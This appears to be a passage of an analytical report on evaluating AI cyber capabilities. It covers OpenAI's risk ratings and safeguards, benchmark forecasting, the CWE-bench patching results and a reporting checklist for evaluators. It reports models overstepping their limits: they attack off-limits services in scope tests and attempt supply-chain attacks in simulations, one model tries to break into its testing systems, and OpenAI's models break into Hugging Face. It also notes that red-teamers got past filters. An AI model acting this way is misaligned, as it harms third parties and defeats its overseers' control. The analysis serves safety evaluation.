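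The rating is still reasonable. Wrongly treating a model as safe would do much more harm than taking a few unnecessary precautions, and AISI's results on Zero Energy have since added support for the second condition. OpenAI has mixed incentives, because a high rating helps advertise a product for security teams but also commits the company to expensive controls.

### What the rating triggered

The August announcement led OpenAI to isolate its test environments more strictly, encrypt the model's weights, monitor every agent running on Astra, and pause work that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI wanted to prevent people from misusing the model and to prevent the model from attacking anyone without being asked.

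OpenAI released Astra to the public despite the rating, with training to refuse harmful requests, filters that can block an answer while the model is writing it, and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. It released GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same rating, only to a small group of approved customers, who by default can send requests only from approved networks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the limited release to concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks if misused.

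How much a user can get from Astra depends heavily on their level of access. With the standard safeguards, it completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit. For organisations in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, it completed 92%.

OpenAI's own testers found new ways around the filters that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI then fixed those, but nobody can be sure the testers found everything, even though they could read the filters' rules and the model's reasoning.

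OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within its authorised scope. It tested this by giving the model a difficult task surrounded by other services that were easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and never did so when it was also given safety instructions. This result may not carry over to other situations, since GPT-6 Astra also did well in OpenAI's alignment tests but attempted supply-chain attacks in about a third of AISI's simulated runs.

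### Whether benchmarks foretold the Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, using at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. If test scores are a good guide to risk, they should have given some warning of this. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, argues that they did. Tests had already found that leading models could discover flaws in real software, exploit them and combine several steps to take over a simulated network.

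Epoch AI also points to its index of cyber benchmarks, on which Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend. Meserole, who had told Congress in June that the latest models were on trend, used different measures, including SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing ordinary software bugs. Researchers had predicted a score of 87% on that test by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of the year, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. Scores that high leave little room for a leap to show, although the share of tasks the models failed had fallen by about two thirds. Epoch AI's index is also more relevant to hacking.

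The disagreement matters less than it seems. If there was a leap, a forecast based on older models' results would have been too low, but many of the new models' results were public before July.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. After an attack, it is easy to pick out the tests that seem to point to it. If the break-in had been at a bank or a power company instead, the same scores would have seemed to predict that. A proper forecast would have given a probability and a date in advance. The nearest thing to one is OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, from December 2025. It reported that scores on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High level. It warned about ability but didn't predict an escape from a test.

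Epoch AI's claim about what the benchmarks predicted is limited to the models' ability. It says that the details would have been hard to foresee and that the models' decision to attack is a separate matter. Its argument about ability is convincing. One of the models was unreleased, so outsiders had no scores for it, but it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores they had.

The benchmarks could not have predicted the conduct, because agents in them are instructed to attack. A more capable model may also attack less often when it has a choice. In AISI's simulations, Claude Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to attack outsiders, while its predecessor did so in most runs. The better early warning was AISI's report that a model given an impossible task tried to break into the testing systems.

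A high score was still enough reason to secure the test environment. If testers know that a model could break out but don't know whether it would, they should assume it will try when they build the environment.

### What defenders gain

The simple model can also account for the benefits of AI. If defenders use AI to fix flaws, fewer attacks succeed, and the second product in the formula could be larger than the first. In July, Epoch AI thought the most capable models had probably been mainly good for security so far, because access was restricted and many more serious flaws were being disclosed and patched. That assessment came before the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the increase in patches doesn't show how many attacks they prevented.

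*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested repair directly. The researchers made 250 tasks by planting flaws in real open-source programs. They told the agent what each program was for and what threats it faced, but not what or where the flaws were. To pass, the agent had to block the researchers' exploits without breaking any of the program's normal functions. The table shows four of the 11 models.

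| Model | Passed per attempt | Passed at least once in four attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 79% | $1.85 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 77% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 73% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58% | 74% | $0.04 |

For defenders, the first column of results matters more than the second. A defender with four different patches may not know which one is correct, since a patch can stop one exploit and leave the flaw open to another. The results may also understate what the models can do, because attempts blocked by a safety filter counted as failures.

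At 4 cents an attempt, even a small project could check its code after every change, but someone still has to install the fixes. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install an update, and attackers need 20 days to work out an exploit from the published fix. The company is exposed for 10 days. If an agent can write the exploit in an hour, the company is exposed for almost all 30 days. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it would have to install updates within about 10 days, and writing the fix faster would not help.

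OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls the present "a defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. The argument is plausible, although OpenAI sells the tools it recommends. Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only a few months, so the window for any particular level of ability is short.

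The balance between attackers and defenders will probably vary by target. Defenders of a browser such as Firefox have the source code, skilled maintainers and automatic updates, so they may well benefit more from AI than attackers do. A hospital with an old scanner that no longer gets updates gains almost nothing from faster patching, but attackers can still use AI to look for flaws in the scanner.

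### What an evaluator should report

Meserole argues that tests should be designed around realistic threats, and that the field also needs studies of how much models help people. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state the assumptions behind their threat models. A reader trying to judge risk from a test needs at least the following:

- **Configuration:** the model version, its tools and safeguards, and who can get the model in that form.
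- **Results:** the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts, and how success changes with spending.
- **Target:** which defences were on, whether anyone was watching for intruders, and how many of the tasks are known to be solvable.
- **Comparison:** how well similar people or agents do on the same tasks with the tools already available, including open-weight models.
- **Conduct:** how often the agent went out of scope, and whether it seemed to think the test was simulated.
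- **Assumptions:** how many attackers the evaluator expects, how much harm each success would do, and how uncertain both estimates are.

Here is an invented example of a useful result: "With filters off, the model took over a patched company network in 8 of 10 attempts, at about $200 each. It set off an alarm in 7 of the 10, and a security team would probably have stopped 5 of those. The best open-weight model succeeded once. Only vetted users can get the model without filters." A reader can tell from this that companies without a security team face more risk than those with one, and that the danger would grow if the model's weights leaked.
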